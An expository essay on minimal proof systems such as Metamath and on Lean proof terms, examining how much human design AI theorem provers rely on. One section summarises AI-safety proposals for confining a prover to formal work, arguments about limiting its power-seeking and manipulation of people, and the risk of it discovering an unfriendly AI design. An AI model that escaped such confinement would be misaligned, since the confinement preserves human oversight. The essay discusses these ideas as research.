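# Minimal proof environments such as Metamath as tests of human-free theorem proving

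## Metamath, proof assistants and the idea of a human-free prover

Metamath is a computer language for mathematical proofs, together with the programs that check them. Norman Megill created it, and volunteers have since used it to build set.mm, a large library of mathematics that starts from the axioms of set theory. (Metamath is unrelated to MetaMath, a dataset of maths questions for training language models.) Metamath is unusual in how little it contains, and its proofs advance by one operation, replacing variables with expressions. Other systems for computer-checked proof, such as Lean, surround their logic with a great deal of software that people wrote to make proving easier. AI researchers have built provers, programs that search for proofs, for both Metamath and Lean.

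The difference affects how much an AI prover relies on human knowledge. A prover that works in Lean can call on procedures that encode the know-how of mathematicians and programmers. A prover that works in Metamath has no such procedures, but whether its proofs can be credited to the machine alone depends on where else it draws on human knowledge.

### From text to kernel

*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016), a paper on an early neural prover for Metamath, calls a proof formal when an algorithm can verify that every step follows directly from earlier steps and known theorems. Mathematicians writing for journals skip the steps they expect a trained reader to supply, so their proofs are not formal in this sense. *Metamath* (Megill and Wheeler, 2019), the language's manual, gives the textbook definition of a proof as a sequence of statements that ends with the theorem, where each statement is either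 an axiom or the result of applying modus ponens to two earlier ones. Modus ponens is the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "P implies Q".

Writing such sequences by hand is slow, so people use proof assistants, software in which they write proofs in a formal language and a machine checks them. The *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of Lean's reference manual describes the stages that text goes through in Lean. A parser turns the characters into syntax trees, and macros rewrite convenient notation into more basic notation. The elaborator then fills in what the human author left implicit. If someone writes x + y, for example, it has to work out what kind of numbers these are and which addition applies to them. It does this partly by unification, which means finding values for variables that make two expressions match. The elaborator also translates recursive definitions into the primitive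 operations of Lean's core theory, and this translation also proves that the function always terminates.

The elaborator's output goes to the kernel, the small trusted program that checks whether a formal proof is valid. The kernel does no unification or syntactic termination checking itself and relies on the elaborator to make everything explicit.

Most Lean users call tactics instead of writing out the proof term, the complete formal object that the kernel checks. A tactic is a program that runs during elaboration and either closes a goal or turns it into simpler goals. For instance, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into the goals P and Q, and another, named `ring`, can close a routine algebraic identity. Lean's *Tactic Proofs* explains that each tactic constructs a piece of the proof term behind the scenes. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type and a proof is a term of that type,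 so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has the type it should have.

Under this arrangement, tactics cannot compromise soundness. A faulty tactic can produce a confusing error message but not a false theorem, because the kernel checks the proof term whatever its origin. Users can therefore write new tactics freely, in Lean itself. *Type Checking in Lean 4* allows the program that finds a proof to be arbitrarily complex, provided that its output is in the kernel's language. Since tactics and the elaborator don't affect what counts as a proof, a researcher can test what they contribute to an AI prover by removing them, without changing the logic. The prover can either write Lean's proof terms directly or use a system that never had tactics.

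### One rule, and one proof in full

According to Megill and Wheeler, Metamath's language has constants and variables, and its checker can only substitute strings of symbols for the variables, as the proof instructs, subject to conditions about which variables must stay distinct. Users must declare even modus ponens in the database, as an axiom with two hypotheses and a conclusion, because it is not built into the program. To make a proof step, one cites an earlier axiom or theorem, replaces each of its variables with an expression (the same expression at every occurrence), and checks that its hypotheses now match, symbol for symbol, lines already proved. The conclusion, after the same replacements, is the new line.

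A small example shows everything that happens. Metamath's *Theorem idALT* derives φ → φ, "if φ then φ", straight from the axioms, by a proof that also appears in several logic textbooks. It needs two axioms and modus ponens. Metamath writes the axioms as φ → (ψ → φ) and (φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ)). To keep their variables apart from the φ of the theorem, it helps to rename them:

- ax-1: A → (B → A)
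- ax-2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- ax-mp: from P and P → Q, infer Q

During the proof φ behaves like a constant. Only A, B, C, P and Q receive substitutions.

| Step | Cites | Substitution | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ax-1 | A := φ; B := φ | φ → (φ → φ) |
| 2 | ax-1 | A := φ; B := (φ → φ) | φ → ((φ → φ) → φ) |
| 3 | ax-2 | A := φ; B := (φ → φ); C := φ | (φ → ((φ → φ) → φ)) → ((φ → (φ → φ)) → (φ → φ)) |
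| 4 | ax-mp, on steps 2 and 3 | P := (φ → ((φ → φ) → φ)); Q := ((φ → (φ → φ)) → (φ → φ)) | (φ → (φ → φ)) → (φ → φ) |
| 5 | ax-mp, on steps 1 and 4 | P := (φ → (φ → φ)); Q := (φ → φ) | φ → φ |

The key step is step 3, a long implication whose first part is exactly step 2, so modus ponens removes that part. The first part of what remains is exactly step 1, so modus ponens removes that too. A reader can check all of this without knowing what the arrow means.

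The checker has even less to do than the table suggests. A stored proof is a list of labels, which the checker processes from left to right with a stack, like a reverse Polish calculator. Just before step 5, the stack holds four entries. The first two state that φ → (φ → φ) and φ → φ are well-formed formulas, and the other two are the theorem φ → (φ → φ) from step 1 and the theorem from step 4. The checker substitutes the formulas in the first two entries for P and Q in the hypotheses of modus ponens, confirms that the hypotheses now equal the other two entries, removes all four and pushes φ → φ. The proof supplies every substitution, so verification needs no matching algorithm, "only a substitution and an equality check", according to Metamath's introductory page. Lean's kernel doesn't do unification either, but Lean has a large elaborator for it, while Metamath leaves it to whoever wrote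 the proof.

One benefit is a very short checker. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, estimate its length at several hundred lines of code, and Megill and Wheeler count more than a dozen verifiers by different people in different programming languages. The drawback is that proofs are long. Polu and Sutskever, who trained the language-model prover GPT-f on Metamath, estimate that a Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times the size of the informal text it formalises, compared with 1 to 3 times in Lean and the similar systems Coq and HOL Light.

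### The same proof backward

Anyone with patience can check the table, but finding it is harder. The difficulty appears as soon as one works through the proof from the goal back to the axioms, the direction in which provers usually search.

To prove φ → φ by working backwards, we look for a rule that could have produced it. Neither ax-1 nor ax-2 could, because both always have an implication to the right of the main arrow, where the goal has only φ. That leaves modus ponens, whose conclusion is the single variable Q and so fits any goal. Setting Q := (φ → φ) turns the goal into two subgoals, P and P → (φ → φ).

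The goal does not determine P, because P occurs in the hypotheses of modus ponens but not in its conclusion. Whalen calls such a variable unconstrained. (A constrained variable occurs in the conclusion, so matching the conclusion against the goal fixes its value.) The prover has to invent an expression for P from infinitely many possibilities. P := φ fails because φ on its own is not provable, and P := (φ → φ) gives the original goal back as a subgoal. The table uses φ → (φ → φ), which is longer than the statement to be proved. This choice closes the first subgoal by ax-1 and leaves (φ → (φ → φ)) → (φ → φ), which again matches neither axiom. The prover must therefore apply modus ponens a second time and invent another formula, φ → ((φ → φ) → φ). The axioms ax-1 and ax-2 then complete the five-step proof, so even such a trivial theorem requires the prover to invent two formulas.

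The right choice of P is not unique, but this helps less than one might hope. According to a note to idALT, any formula ψ can replace some of the φ's in the proof, so P := (φ → (ψ → φ)) works for every ψ. In principle any theorem would do for P, because P → (φ → φ) is provable whatever P is. But the obvious proof of this implication first proves φ → φ, so the prover gains nothing. A useful P must be true and also bring the search closer to the axioms.

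Other theorems raise the same problem as modus ponens. Polu and Sutskever give the example of proving 3 + 2 = 5 by the transitivity of equality, which says that if two things both equal a third, they equal each other. The third thing, 4 + 1, appears nowhere in the goal, and they remark that it "can hardly be discovered mechanically". This is why they tried a language model, which generates expressions. In Whalen's data, some 426,000 of the roughly 1.2 million proof steps in the training portion of set.mm applied a theorem with at least one unconstrained variable, which gives an idea of how often the problem comes up. In *ATG*, a benchmark for generating theorems, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2024) show GPT-4 failing to derive A → A from these same axioms; the model misquoted both an axiom and an intermediate result. This is a single example from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed,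 but it does show that the theorem is harder to derive than it looks.

A library makes the search easier. Metamath's *Theorem id*, from a sister database for intuitionistic logic, proves φ → φ in three steps instead of five. It uses steps 1 and 2 of the table and then cites a lemma called mpd, which permits the inference from φ → ψ and φ → (ψ → χ) to φ → χ. The lemma combines ax-2 and both uses of modus ponens into one step. It still has an unconstrained variable, ψ, but a prover working backward now has to invent one short formula, φ → φ, instead of two longer ones. Somebody noticed that this pattern recurs and named it, and every later prover benefits.

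### Why anyone wants a prover without people in it

Here, a human-free prover means one that gets as little help as possible from human design, which includes any choice or knowledge that people supply. Being human-free is a matter of degree, since people must at least build the computer and choose the logic.

One motive is scientific. Polu and Sutskever argue that theorem proving very likely requires general and flexible reasoning, that a machine can check the results quickly, and that checking lets a prover generate new training problems for itself. They compare it to Go, where AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself. If a prover could get from axioms to serious mathematics the same way, that would be good evidence that search and checking suffice for mathematical reasoning and that human examples are useful but not necessary. The experiment is hard to interpret in a system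 full of tactics, because when a prover closes a goal by calling `ring`, part of the success is due to the people who wrote `ring`.

The other motive comes from AI safety. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI systems should have to supply machine-checkable proofs that their designs and actions meet human specifications. A checker can validate such a proof without regard to its source, so the proof is as good as any other even if the AI that found it has bad aims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a wider research programme on the same idea, and cites Megill's observation that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check the proofs.

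A proof checker protects only against false proofs, so what the prover knows still matters. A capable system could do harm by acting on the world or by manipulating the people who work with it. To limit this risk, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and whose only permitted action is to add to a library of formal facts. They argue that its potential for seeking power is limited because it would never encounter actions with a meaningful effect on the real world, would not learn to communicate with people outside formal work, and would have no significant knowledge beyond its subject. *Why I find Davidad's plan interesting*, an outsider's summary of Dalrymple's ideas, describes such provers as safe to confine because they would be trained only in the game of searching for proofs.

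Dalrymple and colleagues want an agent that is ignorant of the world, which is different from one that is independent of human design. Their agent would read natural-language mathematics and computer science, and they sketch a way of training an expert prover on the whole literature of both fields, formal and informal, which is about as much human mathematics as one could supply. Computer science may also reveal something about the world, since it covers the machines on which the agent would run. *Using LLM's for AI foundation research*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, proposes something closer to a human-free prover: a model that learns only by self-play, proving and disproving random statements of set theory. According to the post, the risk of such a model manipulating people is minimal even if the model is very clever, but its output could still be dangerous, since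 a search for simple and powerful mathematics might turn up the design of an unfriendly AI. No experiment has tested these arguments so far. The safety case would survive a good deal of human help as long as the help consisted of mathematics, but the scientific case would not.

### Where human design gets in

Taking an AI prover from its foundations to its test score, one finds six channels through which people can help it:

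- The logic and the definitions. Somebody chose the axioms and decided how to define a number or a function. Megill and Wheeler describe the choice of axioms as partly arbitrary and "even an art form".
- The tactics and the elaborator, which contain procedures that people worked out and programmed.
- The library lemmas, such as mpd, which record what earlier authors found worth proving once and citing often.
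- The training proofs. Whalen trained on 21,786 theorems from set.mm with their proofs, so the networks had over a million human choices of lemma and substitution to imitate.
- The pretraining text, which a language model absorbs before it sees any formal proof. For Polu and Sutskever's models this included mathematics papers and a question-and-answer site for mathematicians.
- The choice of problems. Someone decides which statements the prover practises on and which ones count as a test, and a well-graded set of exercises is itself a form of teaching.

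The safety researchers Tegmark and Omohundro would not want to close the last of these. They want people to keep control of the specifications, with AI only assisting, because a proof of the wrong property does not protect anyone.

Two claims about Metamath are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that a minimal system removes human design from theorem proving, so a prover working in one achieves its results by itself. The weak claim is that it removes only the tactics and the elaborator, and leaves other sources of human help in place. Whalen's stated aim of "eschewing hand-constructed features" concerns the make-up of the prover and is not the strong claim, though it may sound like it. The prover still learned from human proofs. Human help can also move from the proof system to the training data. Because Metamath has nothing like `ring`, Polu and Sutskever wrote programs that generate proofs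 of routine arithmetic and algebra, and added those proofs to the training data.

Even the weak claim holds only for a prover that works directly with the bare checker. Most of the tools people use to write Metamath proofs work out substitutions by unification, and Megill and Wheeler mention one, mmj2, that automates further steps. A researcher who connects an AI to such a tool gives it human-designed help that Metamath was supposed to exclude.

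## What human choices remain inside Metamath

A prover that doesn't use mmj2 or a similar tool still depends on Metamath's checker, the library volunteers have built for it, and the software the prover's developers wrote to connect it to both. The checker contains the least human design of the three, and the library contains by far the most.

### The checker

Besides running the stack and making substitutions, the checker's only other job is to enforce disjoint-variable conditions. Some theorems hold only when two of their variables are distinct. The set.mm theorem ¬∀x x = y, "not everything equals y", requires x and y to be distinct. Without that condition, one could substitute x for y and get "not everything equals itself", which is false. The checker therefore requires that the expressions replacing two such variables share no variable. A new theorem must also inherit conditions from the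 axioms and theorems used in its proof. If an axiom requires that x not occur in φ, and a proof replaces x with z and φ with "x ∈ y", then the theorem being proved must declare z distinct from both x and y, or the checker rejects the step.

Carneiro (2019) calls this "essentially the whole algorithm" in *Metamath Zero*, a paper on a successor to Metamath. Metamath's checker has none of textbook logic's rules about which variables a quantifier binds and when one may rename them. The library defines these notions where they are needed. Anarcocap-socdem (2024), a user of the Metamath mailing list, says in *Trying to understand 2p2e4* that one verifier, mmverify.py, has about 690 lines.

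The checker is this small partly because it leaves some important matters to people. Metamath treats definitions as axioms, and the checker does not test whether they are harmless. The Metamath Proof Explorer, the website that presents set.mm, gives the example of defining 2 as 1 + 2 instead of 1 + 1. This definition makes it easy to prove 0 = 1, and the checker would accept the proof.

People are also responsible for the grammar. The checker treats a formula as a string of symbols, so the people who write the library have to make sure that every string has only one reading. Suppose the library left out the parentheses around implications. The string ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a false statement, is provable if it means ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥). But one could then read it as (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, and since ⊥ → ⊥ is also provable, modus ponens would give ⊥. As Carneiro notes, set.mm's grammar is unambiguous, but no procedure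 can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous.

Carneiro also wrote a tool, part of mmj2, that verifies all but four of set.mm's definitions. For those four, users rely on arguments made outside Metamath. Metamath's specification doesn't require a definition check, and in 2019 mmj2 was the only one of 17 known verifiers to include one. No tool can confirm that a definition captures the intended concept. If someone swapped the definitions of 4 and 5 throughout, every proof would still pass, and the library would contain a theorem that reads 2 + 2 = 5.

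### The library

The main part of set.mm has over 26,000 proofs, and the total is over 41,000 with the "mathboxes", where contributors develop their own topics. All the proofs rest on 20 axioms and 2 rules of inference for logic and ZFC set theory. Convenience influenced the choice of axioms. Four of the axioms for quantifiers are logically redundant, in that the others already yield all their concrete instances. The Metamath Proof Explorer keeps them because they make it possible to prove general patterns, not only particular formulas, by substitution alone. It also uses a stronger form of one axiom than it needs, because that form is simpler to state and easier to use.

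People also choose the grammar rules, which Wang and Deng (2020) call "generating axioms" in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*. One of them makes (φ → ψ) a formula whenever φ and ψ are formulas. A definition usually adds a grammar rule for a new symbol and an axiom that gives its meaning. The choice of notation affects proofs. Textbooks write the square root sign before its argument, the factorial sign after it and the bar of a complex conjugate above it. In set.mm all three are written as a function symbol followed by an apostrophe and the argument, so that the library's general theorems about function values apply to them. The minus sign in −A is so common that it got a special notation, and the library therefore needs a separate theorem that equal numbers have equal negatives.

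The order of the theorems matters too, because a proof may cite only theorems that appear earlier in the file. Wang and Deng's test follows this order, letting the prover use exactly the theorems that precede each target, which are the ones people had available. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* lists 2 + 2 = 4 as number 12,536, so a prover attempting it can draw on thousands of earlier results. Some of these are lemmas that people wrote for a particular later theorem. The proof of addclpr, for instance, uses addclprlem2, which in turn uses addclprlem1, so a prover tested on addclpr starts after a human author has already divided the work.

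People choose labels such as these as "easy-to-remember hints" to what a theorem states. The hints probably have little effect on language models. GPT-f cites a theorem by writing out its statement rather than its label. The prover in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) does cite labels, but it seems to handle each one as a single token (the unit of text that a model reads and writes), in which case it gets no information from the spelling.

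A more consequential convention is deduction form. Mathematicians routinely suppose φ, derive ψ, and conclude φ → ψ. Textbooks justify this by the Deduction Theorem, but a Metamath proof cannot cite it because it is a theorem about proofs. Contributors get the same effect by putting a common assumption φ in front of every hypothesis and the conclusion. The lemma mpd, which shortened the proof of φ → φ, is modus ponens in this form. The final d marks the form, and a final i marks the version without the common assumption, as New Foundations Explorer's *Theorem a1d* explains for a sister database. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Deduction Form and Natural Deduction* recommends the form to contributors, and another page lists the theorem to use in place of each standard rule of natural deduction, a style of logic designed to resemble ordinary reasoning. As a result, set.mm often states the same fact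 in several forms for different uses.

### 2 + 2 = 4 without lemmas

The Metamath Proof Explorer's proof of 2 + 2 = 4 gives some idea of how much these lemmas shorten proofs. Traced back to the axioms, it uses 2,913 subtheorems with a total of 26,323 steps, and its longest chain of citations is 184 layers deep. If it had to repeat a lemma's whole proof at each use, it would have about 7.4 × 10²⁸ steps. A computer printing a billion steps a second would need more than two trillion years to finish. In the mailing-list thread, Carneiro explains this growth by comparing each theorem to a macro, a short name that expands into a longer text. If theorem 2 uses theorem 1 twice, theorem 3 uses theorem 2 twice, and so on, the length doubles at every layer. The figure applies only to this particular proof, and a cleverer proof without lemmas could be shorter.

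These numbers also depend on editorial decisions. When Anarcocap-socdem ran the count in 2024, the result was 619 subtheorems, 12,178 steps and an expanded length of about 5.9 × 10¹², smaller by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Carneiro attributed most of the change to a reorganisation of the library. The library now proves the basic laws of the real and complex numbers once, restates them as axioms, and has later theorems cite the restated versions. The trace therefore stops before the construction of the numbers from sets, which made the old figures so large. The 2 in this theorem is a complex number, and set.mm also proves 2 + 2 = 4 for the counting numbers of set theory, in fewer intermediate steps.

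### Is a library mathematics or interface design?

Someone who thinks of Metamath as close to human-free could reply that none of this counts against it. They would say that a lemma is a piece of mathematics that follows from the axioms and adds nothing to what one can prove, and that every mathematician, human or machine, works from earlier results. They would say a tactic such as Lean's `ring` differs because it is a program that makes decisions for the prover.

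The last point is right and marks a real difference between the two systems. A lemma does nothing until the prover selects it and supplies the substitution, whereas `ring` finds a whole derivation by itself. But adding no deductive power doesn't distinguish lemmas from tactics, which add none either. Both make proofs short enough to find, and judging by the 2 + 2 = 4 figures, a prover without lemmas would probably not get far.

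The description "mathematical content" also fits some parts of set.mm much better than others. It clearly fits quadratic reciprocity, a famous theorem of number theory in the library. It is hard to apply to mpd, which exists beside modus ponens because people found it awkward to carry assumptions through a proof by hand. The uniform notation for function values is also a design decision, and its stated purpose is to make theorems reusable. A better reply would be that set.mm contains both mathematics and an interface to it, and that Metamath has no separate place to put the interface. Where one draws the line between them matters little to the question of human-free proving, since people supplied both.

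### What machine-learning researchers added

The researchers who trained neural provers on Metamath first removed the grammatical work from the networks' task, rather than connecting the networks directly to the checker. A stored Metamath proof has to include steps showing that every expression it substitutes is well formed, and according to the Metamath Proof Explorer these steps make up most of a proof on disk. Step 2 of the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 on the website is step 21 of the full proof, and four of the hidden steps only establish that (1 + 1) is a legal expression. Whalen discarded these steps and worked with parse trees, which record how an expression is built up. Polu and Sutskever wrote their own Metamath kernel in Python, with a parser that tests whether the expressions GPT-f generates obey the grammar. Lample and colleagues also used a parser to prove the grammatical part.

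Researchers also simplified substitution. Lample and colleagues prove (2 + 2) = 4 with the theorem eqtr4i, a variant of transitivity that infers A = C from A = B and C = B. The goal determines the substitutions for A and C, but not for B. Whalen's program computes the substitutions that the goal determines and uses a neural network to generate the rest. Lample and colleagues train their model to write the theorem's label, then the substitutions it cannot infer from the goal, then an end marker, and finally the substitutions it can infer. During a proof search, the program stops the model at the marker, which saves time and reduces the chance of a mistake. By contrast, in the training examples that Polu and Sutskever print, GPT-f has to write out every substitution, including those the goal determines.

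All this is elaboration, the word Carneiro also uses when his software works out substitutions by unification. But the elaborator is tiny compared with Lean's. It doesn't have to infer the types of numbers or translate recursive definitions. Matching a theorem's conclusion against a goal also has at most one result, so this part of the software involves no judgment about which proofs are promising.

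A slightly larger elaborator could do much more. In Metamath Solitaire, an applet on the Metamath site, the player chooses only which axiom to apply next, and the program uses unification to find the most general theorem that results. The player has finitely many choices at each point and never has to invent a formula from infinitely many candidates, but must still find the right sequence of choices. The three provers left the task of inventing formulas to their networks.

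Some of Whalen's other additions do involve judgment about proofs. One filter prevents the network from using a formula variable unless it already appears elsewhere in the context. For φ → φ, this rules out the many proofs that go through φ → (ψ → φ) with an irrelevant ψ. The theorem can still be proved, because replacing ψ with φ throughout such a proof leaves it valid. Another rule discards substitutions of more than 75 tokens in total, which could exclude a step that a proof needs. The program also looks for any theorem whose hypotheses, after substitution, are all among the assumptions already given, and adds it to the search at once. Lean users would call this a tactic. Whalen wanted to avoid hand-constructed features, but gave the networks four extra numbers with each symbol to describe its position in the parse tree, such as its depth.

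To make up for the missing tactics, Polu and Sutskever wrote a program that generates arithmetic proofs. Adding two numbers of up to 18 digits takes 94 proof steps on average, and a division takes 292, where other systems, such as Lean, generally need one tactic call. The program adds digit by digit in the ordinary way, repeatedly citing set.mm's theorems about decimal numbers. For algebra they wrote a second generator that rewrites simple equations into complicated ones, and they weighted its rewriting rules by hand to get formulas they judged better. The generated proofs made up only about 1 per cent of the training data, but with 100 examples of nine-digit addition, the 700-million-parameter model's success rate on such problems rose from 12 to 76 per cent.

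### What they gained

These researchers give mostly engineering reasons for using Metamath. Polu and Sutskever value that a goal and the list of theorems proved so far completely describe the state of a proof, so a model can read the goal without any history. In Lean, a tactic may leave a blank to be filled later that several subgoals share, and filling it in one subgoal changes the others. Lample and colleagues had to check Lean's proof states for such dependencies before splitting them into separate goals. Their Metamath prover avoids this problem by fixing every substitution when it applies a theorem. The drawback is that it has to choose B in eqtr4i before testing whether either subgoal can be proved.

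Checking is also fast. The reference program verifies all of set.mm in about 8 seconds, according to Carneiro, while Isabelle, Coq and Lean take over an hour to compile their standard libraries. The comparison favors Metamath, because compiling a Lean library includes running its tactics and elaborator. Still, the difference affected research. Lample and colleagues gave each of their Lean provers 48 processor cores, and the Lean experiments used so much processor time that they ran most of their comparative experiments on Metamath and a simple system of their own.

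They also describe tokenization, the division of text into tokens, as trivial in Metamath because spaces already separate the symbols. For Lean they used a general-purpose method to avoid connecting to Lean's parser. Polu and Sutskever say Metamath's appeal is faster prototyping, and that their approach would also work in other formal systems. This convenience is a good reason to choose Metamath, but it doesn't affect how much a prover depends on human work.

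### Metamath Zero

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to keep the small checker and close its gaps. It checks definitions, and it stores expressions as trees so that an ambiguous string can't lead to a contradiction. People must read one file, which states the axioms and the theorems to prove in readable form. A machine may produce the proof, which is in a separate binary file that the verifier treats as if it came from an attacker. Carneiro gives "gigabytes-long machine learned proofs" as one example of what such a verifier should withstand. People who write proofs by hand use a separate program, MM1, which offers unification and a language for writing tactics, and nobody has to trust it. The verifier checks a translation of set.mm in about 195 milliseconds.

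*Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), a paper on software for teaching logic, describes a new proof compiler and verifier based on this design. Developers can add another logical system by declaring its symbols and axioms, without changing the trusted code.

The treatment of definitions may be the human choice that matters most for an AI prover. Nobody can let an untrusted prover add axioms, because it could assume what it was supposed to prove. Definitions in Metamath are axioms, so this ban also stops the prover from introducing concepts unless someone runs the separate definition checker. The prover can still prove new lemmas, but it has to state them in terms that people defined. Carneiro calls this "an untenable expressivity limitation". A proof file in Metamath Zero can contain its own definitions, and the verifier checks that each one is only an abbreviation, so a machine could define its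 own concepts as well as prove its own lemmas.

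## Building proof terms for the kernel directly

Lean's kernel checks new definitions as well as proofs, so an untrusted prover can introduce its own concepts in Lean, as it can in Metamath Zero. The prover can also write proof terms directly instead of using tactics.

Lean users rarely write proof terms by hand, as Aryal (2026) observes in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) calls such terms "lengthy and unwieldy" for all but the simplest propositions. Much of their length is detail that the elaborator normally fills in.

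### One term, short and in full

Take the theorem p ∧ q → q ∧ p, "if p and q, then q and p". In Lean a proof of "p and q" is a pair made of a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. To prove the theorem, then, one writes a function that swaps the members of a pair. Lean's official tutorial does this in four lines that give each half a name. A shorter version is:

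```
fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

This takes a proof h of p ∧ q and returns its second part followed by its first. With everything spelled out, the same term is:

```
fun (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The @ sign means that the writer supplies every argument, including those that Lean usually infers. The elaborator produced the second version from the first by comparing the first with the theorem's statement, which gave the type of h. The angle brackets build a pair of whatever kind the goal requires. Here the goal was a conjunction, so the elaborator used `And.intro`, the rule "from a and b, infer a ∧ b". It likewise translated .2 and .1 into `And.right` and `And.left`. It then filled in six arguments that specify which propositions these three rules apply to.

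Those six arguments are substitutions in Metamath's sense. Writing `And.intro q p` means applying the rule with a := q and b := p, as a row of a Metamath proof would record it. Longer statements need more of these substitutions. Written in full, the expression 2 + 2 must include the types of both inputs and of the result, and the name of the declaration that specifies which addition applies.

According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel uses the names of bound variables only for printing. It refers to each variable by a number that counts outward through the enclosing functions, so h is 0, q is 1 and p is 2, and the body of the term becomes `And.intro 1 2 (And.right 2 1 0) (And.left 2 1 0)`. To check the term, the kernel works out types from the inside outward. Since h proves p ∧ q, `And.right` gives a proof of q and `And.left` gives a proof of p. These are the arguments `And.intro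 q p` requires, in that order, so the whole body proves q ∧ p. The kernel then compares the type of the complete function with the theorem's statement.

### A kernel that computes

So far this is close to what Metamath's checker does, but Metamath requires two matching expressions to be the same string of symbols, while Lean's kernel requires only definitional equality, which means that the expressions become the same once the kernel has computed them. Lean's reference manual lists the permitted computations, which include applying a function to its argument, replacing a defined name with its definition, and running a recursive function.

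As a result, 2 + 2 = 4 has a one-word proof over the natural numbers, `rfl`, which applies the rule that everything equals itself. *Notes on Lean* explains that whether `rfl` works depends entirely on the kernel's definitional equality. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* explains the similar case of 2 + 3 = 5. The elaborator has to find a type and a value a such that "a = a" matches the statement. It chooses the natural numbers and 2 + 3, then has to check that 2 + 3 is the same as 5. It evaluates both sides to 5 and produces the term `@Eq.refl Nat (2 + 3)`. This term proves only that 2 + 3 equals itself and contains no steps of the addition, so the kernel has to do the addition when it compares that result with the theorem.

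A natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number, and the equations n + 0 = n and n + succ(m) = succ(n + m) define addition. Hence 2 + 2 becomes succ(2 + 1), then succ(succ(2 + 0)), then succ(succ(2)), which is 4. For large numbers, Lean's kernel can skip these steps and use the computer's own arithmetic, which also covers multiplication, division, powers and comparisons. The additions that Polu and Sutskever generated averaged 94 Metamath steps, whereas Lean's kernel adds two natural numbers in one evaluation.

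The Metamath Proof Explorer's 2 + 2 = 4 concerns complex numbers, so it is not a fair comparison for `rfl`. Lean has no one-word kernel proof of that statement either. According to course notes from Imperial College London, `rfl` already fails for real numbers, and the proof needs a stronger tactic, `norm_num`.

The kernel also has rules for inductive types, which a user declares by listing the ways to construct their members. It checks that the declaration is safe and uses a matching recursor, a function for both recursion and proof by induction. For the natural numbers, the recursor yields the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. In set.mm, which builds numbers out of sets, people had to prove that principle as a theorem.

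These facilities give human choices a larger role inside Lean's kernel than inside Metamath's checker. Because addition recurses on its second argument, n + 0 = n is true by computation while 0 + n = n needs induction, and with the opposite definition the reverse holds. The kernel also has a strategy for comparing two expressions, using a record of how deeply each definition depends on others to decide which to unfold first. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that large projects such as Mathlib come to rely on the existing kernel being fast in certain cases, so a correct checker that unfolds definitions in another order may be too slow for them.

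### Proof terms as training data

An early use of proof terms in machine learning was to train a prover that still wrote tactics. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, had only about 128,000 examples of human tactic steps from the libraries of Lean 3, an earlier version of Lean. Each of those proofs had also produced a proof term with many parts. Cutting the `And.right` part out of the term above leaves a small exercise with a known answer: given h, a proof of p ∧ q, supply a proof of q.

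Han and colleagues did this at every node of every term and derived nine tasks from the results. In some tasks the model had to predict the missing piece, its type, or the next lemma to apply. In others it had to predict which assumptions the proof would use, what a short term looks like in full, or the library's name for a theorem. Together the tasks supplied more than 21 million examples, over 160 times the number of tactic steps.

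A model with 837 million parameters, pretrained on mathematical text and then trained on tactic steps alone, proved 32.2 per cent of 3,071 held-out theorems. Training on the nine tasks alongside the tactic steps raised this to 48.4 per cent. A search that tried a fixed list of tactics, with no learning, proved 9.9 per cent. Reduced memorisation of the few tactic examples does not seem to explain the gain, because a standard remedy for memorisation, used alone, brought the figure only to 33.6 per cent. Some test theorems had probably appeared in the pretraining text. The best model proved 47.4 per cent when the 755 suspect theorems were excluded, and 37.1 per cent of 2,807 theorems added to the library after the data collection. A prover trained by this method was later used as the Lean prover on miniF2F, a benchmark that also has a Metamath version.

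Han and colleagues explain the gain by noting that proof terms preserve the results of searches by tactics and the elaborator. That makes the terms a poor source of data for anyone who wants to avoid tactics, because a model trained on them learns from the people who programmed the tactics, even if it never calls one. Aryal, who compared the terms in Mathlib with those in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics, argues that a term reflects the tools as much as the author. For instance, a tactic for integer arithmetic writes a certificate of its answer into the term. Aryal estimates that such certificates account for about a third of the measured difference between the two libraries' mixes of proof steps.

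### Searching for terms

*Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (Norman and Avigad, 2025) describes Canonical, a program that searches exhaustively for a term of a given type. It learns nothing from human proofs.

Canonical proves p ∧ q → q ∧ p roughly as follows. The goal is an implication, so the term must be a function, and Canonical writes `fun h` followed by a hole of type q ∧ p. It then tries `And.intro ?a ?b ?x ?y`, with a new hole for each argument. The result has to be q ∧ p, which forces ?a := q and ?b := p. The hole ?x must now be filled with a proof of q, and `And.right ?c ?d ?z` is a candidate. Matching the types forces ?d := q but leaves ?c undetermined, like the P in modus ponens. Canonical can leave ?c open and work on ?z, which must prove ?c ∧ q. The assumption h fits there, which forces ?c := p. Canonical fills ?y the same way.

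So the search never has to guess ?c. Lample and colleagues' Metamath prover would have had to supply it before it was clear whether it helped. Norman and Avigad give the example of a goal that asks for a number n and a proof that n = 1000, where it is much better to fill in the proof first than to try 0, 1, 2 and so on. Postponing the choice doesn't always work, but it often removes the need to choose. Canonical averaged only 1.6 options per step on the harder benchmark problems.

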